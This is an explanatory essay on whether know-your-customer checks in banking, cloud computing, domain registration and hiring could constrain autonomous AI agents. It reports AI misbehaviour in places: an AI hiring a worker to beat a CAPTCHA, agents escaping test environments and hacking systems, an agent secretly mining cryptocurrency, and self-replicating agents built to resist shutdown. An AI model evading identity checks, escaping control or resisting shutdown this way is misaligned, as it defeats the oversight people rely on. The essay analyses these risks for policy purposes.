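# Identity checks in banking, cloud computing, domain registration and hiring as constraints on autonomous AI agents

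## What identity checks are, and why the law cannot punish an AI agent directly

An identity check is any step at which a seller demands proof of who a customer is. Banks run the strictest checks, because know-your-customer (KYC) rules require them to verify a customer's identity before providing service and to monitor the account afterwards. Governments aimed these rules at money launderers and terrorists. Cloud-computing firms, domain registrars and the sites where people hire one another run lighter checks, many of them by choice. Since about 2025, lawyers, AI researchers and at least one central-bank employee have asked whether identity checks could also constrain AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions over many steps, such as buying services or sending messages, with little human direction. No one can jail, sue or fine an AI agent, but an agent that acts alone still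 has to buy most of what it needs, often from firms that ask customers for a name.

An agent that writes market reports and sells them online would still need a server, a web address, a way to receive money and occasionally a person to photograph a shopfront if its operator died. It could arrange much of this with very little human help. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and sells web addresses, announced that agents could open an account, start a paid subscription, register an address and put a site online without a human filling in a form. An agent with no user still cannot start this process, because Stripe, the payments firm that designed the system with Cloudflare, vouches for the identity of a logged-in user, and a human must accept Cloudflare's terms. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. If the operator logged in and accepted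 the terms before dying, it is unclear which later step would alert anyone to the death.

Hiring a person for an errand looks easier for an AI agent than paying them. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* page advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles. An agent can post a job there and put the fee in escrow, and the verification on offer is for workers. But an Iranian lawyer who signed up writes in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* that payment ran through ordinary card and bank-transfer networks. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a small self-published experiment with the same limit. An AI makes the business decisions, but a human first had to set up the bank-side accounts and hand over a prepaid card.

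### How the law deters, and where it fails with software

Ordinary deterrence has four steps. Investigators identify what did the harm, then attribute the act to a legal person, meaning a human or organisation that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A court punishes that person and, if the person owes money, seizes property to pay the debt. All four steps go wrong when software does the harm, for different reasons.

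Identification fails because agents multiply and disappear. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an assistant speed up the home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and delegates work to a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can say how many AI agents took part or which of them decided to use the access point.

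Even if investigators identify the AI system responsible, they still need a person to hold liable, because an AI system has no legal personality and so nobody can sue or prosecute it, as the Law Commission of England and Wales explains in *AI and the Law* (2025). The Commission gives the example of a company that lets an AI system write to investors with no human checking the messages. The system learns that false statements sell better and starts making them. The relevant offence requires the company to have known the statements were false or to have been reckless about it, and the Commission thinks either could be hard to prove. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers whether each party in several such scenarios would be criminally liable. Of twenty outcomes, only one produced clear liability, that of a user who sets out to commit a crime with an agent. In ten, liability depended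 on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and in nine the party was not liable. These counts reflect one scholar's reading of the law and do not measure how often each type of case would occur.

American legislators are reinforcing the rule that an AI agent cannot be a legal person. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee as having banned AI personhood by statute, and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that a similar bill passed Oklahoma's House 94 to 2. Some scholars, including Arbel's group, would instead give agents a company form of their own.

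No statute would fix the problem of choosing what to punish. Krook points out that if a court bans one running copy of an agent, the user can open a new session or account and carry on. If the court bans the whole model, it punishes every other copy, nearly all of which did nothing wrong. Serial numbers for agents don't solve this, since a new copy can have a new number.

Seizure looks more promising, and it has an old precedent. Courts can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it did, which spares the victim from chasing an owner who may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) suggests that courts could treat an agent the same way and seize its working capital or "arrest" its software. The comparison fits the capital better than the software. A ship exists in only one place and eventually has to enter a harbour,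 but an agent's files can sit in several places at once, so seizing one copy may achieve little. The agent's bank balance and rented server are more like the ship, because each is held by a particular firm that a court can give orders to.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this is new. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a legal statement on unintended harms. According to the law firm Freshfields, its main conclusion is that existing English law can generally deal with such harms, because courts can allocate responsibility among the people and companies involved. That seems right when those people and companies can be identified, but existing law is much less help when nobody can find any of them.

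### Known, hidden and missing principals

So a great deal turns on the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts.

When an agent has a *known principal*, its acts can be traced to somebody with a name and address, whom a court can summon. Cloudflare's customers are in this position, since each agent acts for a logged-in user. Arbel and colleagues call this link "thin identity" and liken it to the KYC rules in banking. The link does not settle liability, since the owner may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The owner may also be unable to pay a judgment.

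A *hidden principal* is someone who benefits from an agent's acts but can't be traced. The user may be anonymous, or may control the agent through shell companies. Arbel and colleagues expect many users to hide, even those with no criminal plans, because anyone who runs an agent risks liability and so has a reason to make its acts hard to trace. Hiding is also easy. They reckon that starting a new copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a sham company.

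An agent has *no principal* when whoever launched it is gone or can no longer control it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) gives three ways this could happen: the owner dies, the owner loses the cryptographic keys that control the agent, or the agent belongs to an online collective whose members drift away. If the agent earns enough on a blockchain to cover its own costs, nothing visible changes, and there is, in the paper's words, "no operator to subpoena". The paper is speculative design, but some of the technology exists. Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024, runs agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to cover their costs and produce successor agents. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes most agents as dependent on computing power and tools that a human operator supplies. It treats the self-sustaining agent, one that earns enough to pay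 for its own operation and needs no human sponsor, as an emerging prospect.

An AI agent with a hidden principal looks the same from outside as one with no principal, and *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) distinguishes only between AI that can be traced to a creator and AI that cannot. Whether the principal is hidden or missing matters for enforcement. Investigators may find a hidden human, who will care about the result, but searching for a dead one uses up their time and leaves the agent running.

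Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) for their work on agent economies, observe that no identity or registration system for AI agents exists yet. Existing identity checks were designed for humans and companies.

### The steps of a know-your-customer check

The US rule for banks describes the fullest version of an identity check. Its July 2026 text is under *Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

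Before opening an account, a bank must collect the customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. The identification number is a taxpayer number for Americans and may be a passport number for foreigners. The rule covers individuals and entities such as corporations, partnerships and trusts. An AI agent is neither, so it can use an account only through an individual or entity that holds one.

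Next the bank verifies the details. It can use documents, such as a driving licence or certified articles of incorporation, or other methods, such as comparing the details with a credit agency's records. The bank needs only a "reasonable belief", not certainty, that it knows the customer's true identity. It may finish verifying within a reasonable time after the account opens, and it sets the terms for using the account until then. It must also check the customer against official lists of known or suspected terrorists.

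Documents proving that a company exists show little about who runs it, so the bank must also look for the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company or account. A companion rule requires this, and CustomsMobile, a site that republishes US regulations, showed that rule as current in February 2026. This step is the one most directly relevant to hidden principals.

The same companion rule requires the bank to understand what the account is for, build a risk profile of the customer, monitor the account for suspicious transactions and, depending on the risk, update what it knows about the customer. For an agent whose principal has died, this monitoring matters more than the opening check, which the account passed while the owner was alive.

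When a bank sees suspicious activity, it files a Suspicious Activity Report with the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau. The identification rule requires each bank to decide in advance when it will refuse to open an account and when it will close one after attempts to verify the customer have failed. Banks freeze accounts, holding the money so that nobody can move it, mainly under sanctions law and court orders. After an account closes, the bank must keep the customer's identifying details for five years.

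American law requires banks to take all of these steps. Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, notes that card networks, payment-messaging systems and exchanges also have legal duties to monitor and restrict illegal flows. Sellers outside finance have far more freedom to decide how much to ask. The difference is greatest when one firm relies on another's check. A bank may do that only if the reliance is reasonable, the other institution is federally regulated and has its own anti-laundering duties, and it certifies every year that it is doing the work. In Cloudflare's system, Stripe does the vouching, but Cloudflare invites "any platform with signed-in users" to do it too.

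Voluntary checks can be as strict as legally required ones, or stricter. The lawyer writing in JURIST could not take paid tasks on RentAHuman from Iran. The site cited no law for the refusal, and the lawyer argues that compliance software routinely blocks far more than sanctions require.

Each service in the opening example is a possible chokepoint, a service so hard to do without that whoever controls it can cut a user off.

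| Service | What it supplies to an agent | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Banking and payments | A way to receive, hold and spend ordinary money | Banks and payment firms, under legal duties |
| Compute (computing power, usually rented by the hour) | Somewhere to run | The cloud provider, which may rely on a payment firm's check |
| Domain names | A stable web address where customers can find it | The registrar that sells the name |
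| Hiring | Hands, eyes and a human presence | The hiring site; on RentAHuman the advertised check is of the worker |

### What "restoring enforcement" can mean

People who hope identity checks will restore the law's reach over agents may be thinking of any of four results, and a check can produce one without the others.

*Exclusion* means that a seller refuses the agent. The report-writing agent has no user to log in to Stripe, so it can't get a server that way. Exclusion works even if nobody knows who is behind the agent, and nobody is punished.

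*Attribution* means that investigators find a human who answers for the agent. It is the only one of the four that restores ordinary deterrence, since a human can fear a fine or a prison sentence. Attribution is nearly automatic when the principal is known. If the principal is hidden, the whole contest is over whether investigators can identify them. If no principal is left, investigators can find at most an heir or a go-between, meaning a human who lent a name, account, address or body to someone who could not or would not pass a check.

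*Cut-off* means that a firm freezes or closes an account the agent is already using. Denton describes withdrawing access to the big payment networks as a de facto "kill switch". Agents that run on a blockchain may not stay shut down. Hu and Fangting point out that such an agent stops when its wallet can no longer pay, and starts again as soon as anyone adds funds, even decades later.

*Delay* means that the check adds time and cost without directly stopping the agent. The added cost can still be too much for a self-sustaining agent, which has to cover its expenses from what it earns. If it clears $300 a month after paying for its server, and the only person willing to hold a bank account for it wants $400 a month, it cannot afford the account, even though no bank has refused it.

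## The case that identity checks can hold agents back

The most developed case for relying on identity checks is about money. Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations division, made it in September 2025 as a personal view, not as Bank policy. He argues that a capable agent may have no single off switch, because it can run on several cloud services in several countries and may resist a shutdown. He therefore looks for something an agent depends on that somebody already controls.

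### Why money makes a good control point

Governments that want to restrain AI have mostly focused on chips. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that a regulator can detect, measure and deny it, and the chip supply chain depends on a few firms. But controlling training does little to restrain existing models, which keep getting more capable. Denton uses "unhobbling", a term from the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, for gains that come after training and need little extra computing power, such as those from better prompts or access to a web browser.

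Denton treats the ability to pay as another such gain, and possibly a crucial one, because an agent with money can pay for what it cannot do itself. It could rent computers to copy itself onto, buy advertising to change what people think of AI, or hire people. He notes that in 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the errand site Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to tell humans from machines.

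He then argues that payments share the properties that make chips governable. They are quantifiable because every payment has an amount, and concentrated because most pass through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems. They are detectable because those firms can see them, and excludable because the firms can refuse a customer. Money-laundering and sanctions law already relies on these powers, so governments could build on existing rules.

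Financial access is also easy to take back. Under the approach Denton calls "reversible unhobbling," regulators let agents have accounts but can later tighten the terms, or relax them if the fears turn out to be overblown.

The last step in the argument makes it hard to dismiss just because some agents get past the checks. "Enforcement need not be perfect", Denton writes, provided that the network is centralised enough to "impose adequate frictions on undesired behaviour". Suppose the agent that clears $300 a month pays a go-between $1,200 for the use of a bank account. If the account lasts a year, it costs the agent $100 a month and the business survives. If the bank's monitoring closes the account after two months, it costs $600 a month and the agent goes broke, even though the opening check failed completely. An agent with a rich hidden principal, however, can absorb the cost.

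Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) explain the reason for working on an agent's surroundings in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the framework Denton draws on. They compare most safety research, which tries to improve the model's own behaviour, to driver training. Roads also have traffic lights and speed cameras, which work on bad drivers too. In their words, "restricting an agent's interactions correspondingly restricts the agent's potential negative impacts". They want agents to carry something like a number plate that links them to a human or company, much like the "thin identity" of Arbel and colleagues. A bank account already provides that link by default, but many other online services can trace an act only to a pseudonym.

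### What states have done with financial networks

Denton takes his view of concentration from *Weaponised interdependence*, a study by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) of how states use economic networks against one another. Networks tend to grow hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining where everyone else already is, and leaving makes sense only if many others leave too. A state with legal authority over a hub can see what passes through it. This is known as the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. The state can also cut others off from the hub or penalise them for using it, which is called the *chokepoint effect*.

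Their main case is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets anti-laundering standards, asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it was a carrier like a telephone company. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records, which SWIFT found hard to resist because it kept a copy in Virginia. For years afterwards, the Treasury secretly used the data to trace terrorist money.

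In 2012 the United States and the European Union used SWIFT as a chokepoint against Iran. In February a US Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian institutions. In March the EU, under American pressure and with its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, banned financial messaging for the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. Iran's foreign minister later made ending the ban a top priority in the nuclear talks. When the United States threatened SWIFT again in 2018, SWIFT dropped key Iranian institutions despite the EU's objections.

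So a government can quickly use a private hub to enforce the law. But SWIFT knew which banks to disconnect, whereas someone has to detect an agent working through an ordinary customer's account before anyone can cut it off. The Treasury's tracking programme is a better parallel, since investigators used payment records to find people they did not yet know about. They were looking for human networks, though, and an agent with no principal has no such network to find.

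Farrell and Newman use the internet as a contrasting case. American firms ran most of its hubs, and by one estimate they cite, 70 percent of the world's web traffic passed through Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia. The US government spied on that traffic on a large scale but rarely cut anyone off. It had few legal powers to make technology companies exclude people, and it believed that an open internet served its interests. In 2016 it gave up its formal authority over ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names. This complicates the case that identity checks can hold AI agents back, because two of the services agents need, rented computers and web addresses, are part of the internet, where having the hubs within reach was not enough for the government to exclude people.

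### Denton's five tools

Denton suggests a two-tier financial system in which people keep the freedom they have now and agents operate inside a fenced-off tier. He lists five possible rules for that tier:

1. Compulsory registration of any wallet that an agent controls, a wallet being the account or software it pays from.
2. Tighter management of APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests, such as payment orders, to another.
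3. Limits on what an agent's wallet may pay for, or caps on the number or value of its payments.
4. Systems that flag unusual payments by agents and escalate them.
5. "Pre-positioned denial of service powers", meaning authority arranged in advance to refuse agents financial services in high-risk situations.

Cloudflare already applies a private version of the cap, with a default limit of $100 a month. Registration is weaker than it looks because people who want to hide their control of an agent have every reason not to register. Flagging and caps have a similar weakness, since a bank can apply them only to payments it knows an agent is making. Emergency refusal is the closest tool to a kill switch, but it also depends on knowing which accounts to refuse.

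Denton leaves open who would hold these powers. A central bank might take the emergency controls where financial stability is at risk, consumer regulators might run the register, and industry might write the interface standards. Alternatively, a new authority could do all three.

Official policy lags behind. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, conceded that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She raised market-wide kill switches only as an idea to explore, for use if faulty trading models cause a market meltdown, and noted that the UK Treasury plans to consult on payments made by AI agents. In *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a follow-up to Denton's post, Munday (2026), a colleague at the Bank, asks whether a central body should mandate agent identity.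 The identity schemes do not work together, and some function only with particular card networks. This slightly weakens the concentration argument, because even if payments run through few firms, a firm that bars an agent may have no way to identify it to the others.

### The reply on cryptocurrency

An agent can hold cryptocurrency without a bank's approval. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) accepts that banks can control the movement of ordinary money, but argues that the design of blockchains prevents the same controls. Even after someone identifies a harmful transaction, there may be no practical way to stop it.

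Denton argues that most things worth buying, including labour, still belong to the regulated economy. An agent paid in cryptocurrency therefore needs an off-ramp, a service such as an exchange that converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and regulators can monitor these services. He also expects cryptocurrency to develop its own hubs, because complex networks tend to concentrate whatever their purpose. Likely hubs are the exchanges and the issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for ordinary money at a fixed value.

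The two sides disagree less than it seems, because one is discussing transfers on the blockchain and the other the points where money enters and leaves it. Denton's first answer gets weaker as more sellers accept cryptocurrency directly, and he limits it to conditions "at present". Farrell and Newman, the scholars he relies on, are less confident than he is about the second. Discussing Russia's reported interest in a blockchain payment system, they wrote that such a ledger "could mute chokepoint strategies".

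### Computers and hired labour

The idea of using customer checks against AI systems themselves is older than Denton's post. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, October 2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a leading model. The proposal was aimed mainly at foreign militaries and careless developers, but footnote 22 considers a customer that is itself an AI model, behaving like a computer worm and seeking more computers to copy itself. Egan and Heim write that providers should ensure that those who get access are "legitimate legal entities", so that rogue AI systems cannot gain access.

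The footnote is an early statement of the whole position. But the scheme Egan and Heim propose would not hold agents back, because it covers only computing on the scale needed to train a frontier model and leaves out the computing needed to run a finished one. Self-copying takes far less computing power than training, and the models in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) run on hardware that rents for between $1 and $8 an hour. Egan and Heim do suggest light checks on all cloud customers as a possible lower tier, and the footnote's idea would work only with that tier. They also argued, two years before Denton, that cloud access is reversible, because a company can shut off a customer at any time, while a government cannot recall an exported chip.

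In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute extend the checks to hired labour. For emergencies in which an AI system is already loose, they propose requiring customers of cloud providers, online financial services and work platforms such as Upwork to pass strong KYC or "proof-of-humanity" checks, which establish that a customer is a real person. They argue that finding the machines on which a rogue AI is running "could be very difficult or effectively impossible", so authorities should also stop it gathering resources. The checks can block an AI even if nobody learns that the customer they turned away was one.

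### Four assumptions

The case holds only if agents need the services that check identity, the checks detect agents, go-betweens are scarce or easy to deter, and few countries opt out of requiring the checks. Later sections test each condition against the evidence.

*Agents need the checked services.* Denton writes that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale", adding "at least within today's global economic system". An agent that breaks into other people's computers pays no cloud bill. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns, citing Anthropic research from October 2026, that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to data centres. Such an agent would still need money to hire a worker or buy goods. Agents may therefore need the checked services to do business, but not merely to keep running.

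*The checks detect agents.* An agent using a real customer's account avoids the identity check made when the account was opened, so detecting it depends on monitoring. Firms monitor well when they face consequences for failure. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers.

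*Go-betweens are scarce or can be deterred.* Denton's own Taskrabbit example weakens his argument here, because a hired human got the model past a CAPTCHA, which is a very crude identity check. That worker risked nothing, whereas someone who lends out a bank account may lose it or face prosecution. Deterrence therefore depends on how much that risk raises the price of hiring a go-between. Barnett and colleagues evidently doubt that checks alone are enough, because they also propose publicity campaigns to persuade people not to cooperate with rogue AI. Munday argues that agentic AI always requires a human to deploy it and that whoever does so stays legally responsible. If so, there is always someone to deter, at least at the start.

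*Few countries opt out.* The 2012 cut-off worked because both powers with leverage over SWIFT took part. Farrell and Newman expect states to build alternatives the more often others use hubs as weapons, and Egan and Heim warn that American checks on cloud customers could push some customers towards looser jurisdictions. An agent can move more easily than a company, and might need only one willing bank. But money in a lax country is of limited use until a bank elsewhere accepts a transfer, and the United States can put pressure on foreign banks through the accounts they hold with American ones. If identity checks can hold agents back despite such havens, this dependence on banks elsewhere is the most likely reason.

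## The case that agents will do without the checked services

*Self-Sovereign Agent*, by Wenjie Qu, Xuandong Zhao, Jiaheng Zhang and Dawn Song, argues that agents could soon manage without banks, and without depending on any one seller that asks for a name. Such agents would not need to find a willing bank in a lax country. The agent the paper describes can earn enough to cover its running costs, move or copy itself between computers so that no single party can easily shut it down, and change its own methods when conditions change. The paper does not recommend building one, but it expects that somebody could before long.

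### Four levels of independence

They lay out the route in four levels. Level 1 covers ordinary agents, which depend on a human sponsor for accounts, computers and payment methods. The sponsor can stop the agent by ending the program or withdrawing its passwords.

An agent reaches level 2 when it controls its own money, for instance in a cryptocurrency wallet, and can expect to earn at least what it costs to run. Suppose the agent that sells market reports has reached level 2 and holds $5,000, enough to pay for its server for years. It still runs on one provider's machine, under an account in its dead operator's name. If the provider closes that account, the agent stops, and nothing is left running that could spend the money. Qu and colleagues call this tie to a particular host or "identity-gated account" the "choke point" of level 2. A shutdown works whatever the agent's balance, and the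 provider doesn't have to find the money or know that the operator is dead.

At level 3 the agent treats every computer as disposable. It rents a new one and passes its keys, instructions and memory to a copy there. The line of copies lasts as long as new ones start faster than anyone takes the old ones down. A level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies and code, test the changes and undo those that fail. A developer could launch a level 4 agent and leave it to run on its own.

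The doubtful step is the one from level 2 to level 3. Renting a new computer normally requires an account with a cloud provider, so the agent may have to pass the same kind of check that made it vulnerable, and money alone won't be enough to pass it. Qu and colleagues answer that a growing number of services accept cryptocurrency for cloud computing and access to language models, and that payment systems designed for machines are appearing. But a seller can accept cryptocurrency and still ask who is paying, so this helps their case less than it seems to. Still, the agent needs only a handful of providers to be lax.

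### "Prevalence, not existence"

They consider the objection that cloud providers, platforms and governments will keep such agents out. They accept that central control can raise barriers, but argue that an agent can spread itself across several providers and countries, and that a wallet makes it less dependent on any one sponsor, so control "affects prevalence, not existence".

They also don't expect the law to deter everyone who might launch a self-sovereign agent. Legal liability requires an owner who can be held responsible, and such an agent may not have one for long. Some people would release one as an experiment, or out of ideology or malice, and they would have little reason to hesitate because launching one costs little. Munday may be right that a human always deploys the agent, but that person may be anonymous and no longer involved.

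Developers who only want money also have a motive to build agents that do without the checked services. Much of what goes wrong for a working agent comes from platforms, which suspend accounts, slow down access or change their rules. An agent that relies on no single platform is a safer source of income. If that is right, stricter identity checks would give developers one more reason to build agents that avoid the checks.

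Investigators can also follow the profits. Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the earnings of an agent's copies. Each copy may keep what it earns, share one wallet with the other copies and the developer, or keep a private wallet and pass part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. They expect the shared wallet and the tax to appear first, since both pay the developer. If so, most of the first self-funding agents will have a hidden principal who collects the money and has to spend it somewhere. Agents with no principal, which are harder to investigate, would come later or from people who aren't seeking profit.

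The "prevalence, not existence" argument is hard to refute, but it concedes much to Denton. He asked only for "adequate frictions", and checks that kept such agents rare would largely satisfy him. Qu and colleagues reply that rare things can still matter, and point to early malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains, all of which began on the fringe. Yet they also recommend frictions: watching for unusual patterns in automated renting of computers, making fully automated participation more expensive, and requiring proof of a human in sensitive settings. So they disagree with Denton mainly about how much harm the few agents that get through could do.

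### What still holds such agents back

Qu and colleagues conceded in April 2026 that nobody had yet built a fully self-sovereign agent. They blamed weak earning power, unreliability over long periods, and cost, but all three obstacles have shrunk since.

Their evidence on agents' earning power is a 2.5 percent success rate on freelance projects. Scale Labs developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and describes it in *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The test uses 240 projects that freelancers on the work platform Upwork had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and audio. The median project cost $200 and took a human 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The 2.5 percent was the best score when the test came out in 2025.

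The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score by July 2026 was 15.8 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on its release in November, against 17.9 percent for the version before it and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Part of the rise to 15.8 percent came from better working conditions. The first agents could spend at most $30 per project, whereas Fable 5 could spend up to $150, work for up to 24 hours, and use a second AI agent that criticised drafts until they improved. An agent in business could arrange the same things if it could pay for them.

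Doing the work is only part of making a living. The agents tested for the index never sold anything on Upwork, although Qu and colleagues cite it as a demonstration of agents completing projects there. Researchers gave them briefs that humans had already fulfilled, and left out projects that required direct contact with a client. An agent that sold its work on Upwork would have to open an account, find customers and collect its fee. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that the tasks in this index and two similar tests are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not show that AI can do a whole job. Epoch later gave six models, including Fable 5.2, tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch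 expects of an employee.

A self-sustaining agent doesn't have to meet that standard, though. It can turn down jobs it does badly, and as Qu and colleagues point out, it only needs to be profitable in some narrow line of work, perhaps only some of the time.

Cost still rules out a lot of that work. If an agent spent the full $150 on every attempt and succeeded 15.8 percent of the time, it would spend about $950 for each project a client accepted. At 41.3 percent it would spend about $360, which is between the median price of the projects in the index ($200) and the average ($633). These figures are rough, since an agent might not use its whole budget and might do best on the cheap projects. Model prices are also falling. Anthropic charges a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, and weaker models cost far less. The AI developer MiniMax says its M2.5 model costs about a dollar an hour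 to run in some configurations. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At MiniMax's rate, that would pay for a little over eight days of continuous running, before any other expenses.

The worry about reliability is that a small early mistake can spoil a long task. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can now work for days on loosely defined engineering problems and flag results that don't reproduce. Handling money leaves less room for error. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Bill Marino and Ari Juels mention an agent that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000, and another that an attacker tricked into handing over $100,000. Banks can often reverse a mistaken payment, but an agent that leaves the banking system to escape its checks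 loses this protection, because nobody can reverse a payment on a blockchain.

An agent that avoids the checked services may also have to give up the best models. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2, the strongest earner on the index, through its own platform and those of the big cloud companies, so the seller can withdraw access to it. By default, Anthropic also keeps users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. An agent could avoid the seller by running an open-weight model, but Scale Labs listed none among its results in July 2026, so the index does not measure what such an agent could earn.

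### Whether a wallet makes an agent independent

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that agents operate in an economy without identity checks. Besides the banks' checks, card networks require a business to have legal registration and a tax number. Xu calls these barriers "insurmountable" for agents, which have no legal status. To hold cryptocurrency, by contrast, an agent needs only a private cryptographic key to sign payments and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. A program can generate both keys as soon as it starts running.

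Xu argues that agents would also prefer this system because they can neither sue nor be sued, so they need another way to enforce deals. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can hold the buyer's payment and release it once the seller submits proof that the work is done. Xu adds that agents may make payments too small for card networks. A payment processor might charge at least 30 cents, while a single query to a model might cost a tenth of a cent. Xu also proposes markets for computing power, where chip owners list their hardware and agents bid for it from their wallets with money they have earned.

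Agents already use banks and cards through accounts that belong to humans, as the Cloudflare system shows, so "insurmountable" is too strong a word for the barrier to using them at all. Xu's main objection is that such an agent remains a tool, and that even a company set up on its behalf would depend on human directors or beneficiaries. This objection concerns independence, and it gives no reason to think that an agent content to work through a human account would leave the checked services.

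The alternative also works better for some purchases than others. A smart contract can check the proof that a computer performed a calculation, but it has to rely on someone's report of whether a photograph shows the right shopfront.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, rejects the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. It distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. An agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on its own perception and learning, and modern agents have plenty of this. It has "execution autonomy" if it can withstand tampering, censorship and shutdown. A wallet provides neither. It lets an agent pay without a human approving each transaction, but ordinary financial systems can also do that, and whoever administers the servers can still switch the agent off.

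Allen and colleagues are right about the wallet itself, and Qu and colleagues would agree, since their level 2 is a rich agent on a server that someone else controls. But Allen and colleagues also list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency. The two statements are compatible if the danger lies in where the agent runs. Juels, who co-edited the survey, and Marino describe a service that lets developers run agents on a blockchain network. Its machines have sealed areas that keep an agent's keys and workings secret from the machine's owner. The owner can still shut the machine down, but that may not stop the agent if other machines on the network can take over.

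It is uncertain how far an agent could rely on such networks. Allen and colleagues think that for small jobs such as running a trained model, which is most of what a self-sustaining agent would need, renting chips from scattered owners is likely to be cheaper than using a big cloud company. But they warn that nobody has enough data to predict when these networks save money. They also say that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". Such a project would have an operator whom a court could order to stop serving an agent.

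### Breaking in

All these routes assume that the agent pays for its computers. An agent that can break into other people's computers needs no account and avoids every identity check, because the owners of those computers never took it on as a customer. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of agents leaving test environments and hacking other systems.

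Such an agent might not need customers either. Marino and Juels report that researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba found one of their agents secretly setting out to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Miners earn coins by doing calculations for a blockchain, which requires no client or employer. An agent that mined on stolen machines could earn coins without dealing with any firm that checks identity, though it would probably earn slowly.

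Computer security is the defence against agents that hijack computers, and it has one advantage over identity checks. A cloud provider earns money from a customer who turns out to be an agent, so it has some reason not to check carefully. The owner of a hijacked computer gains nothing and pays for the extra electricity, so they have a strong reason to find and remove the intruder.

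## The case for registering agents and naming a responsible person

Some writers would let agents pass identity checks openly, provided each one carries proof of who is responsible for it. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that most AI governance has focused on the content of rules and neglected the infrastructure that makes them work, such as a register of autonomous agents. In August 2026 Hadfield and the Center for AI Safety hosted a workshop on that infrastructure. The proposals that AI Frontiers published afterwards start with IDs and registration, so that victims can trace harm to a responsible party. The AI AGENT Act, a proposed US law, would have the government's standards institute identify technical standards for agents to authenticate themselves to online platforms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial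 Intelligence*.

Checks built for humans fail on agents in two ways. First, according to a payments firm's technology chief quoted in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026), anti-fraud systems look for behaviour unlike a human customer's, so a 3 a.m. purchase from a cloud server looks suspicious even though it is routine for an agent. Second, an agent using its owner's login looks exactly like the owner. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls this impersonation and recommends that services replace it with delegation, in which the agent proves that it acts for a user but stays distinguishable from that user.

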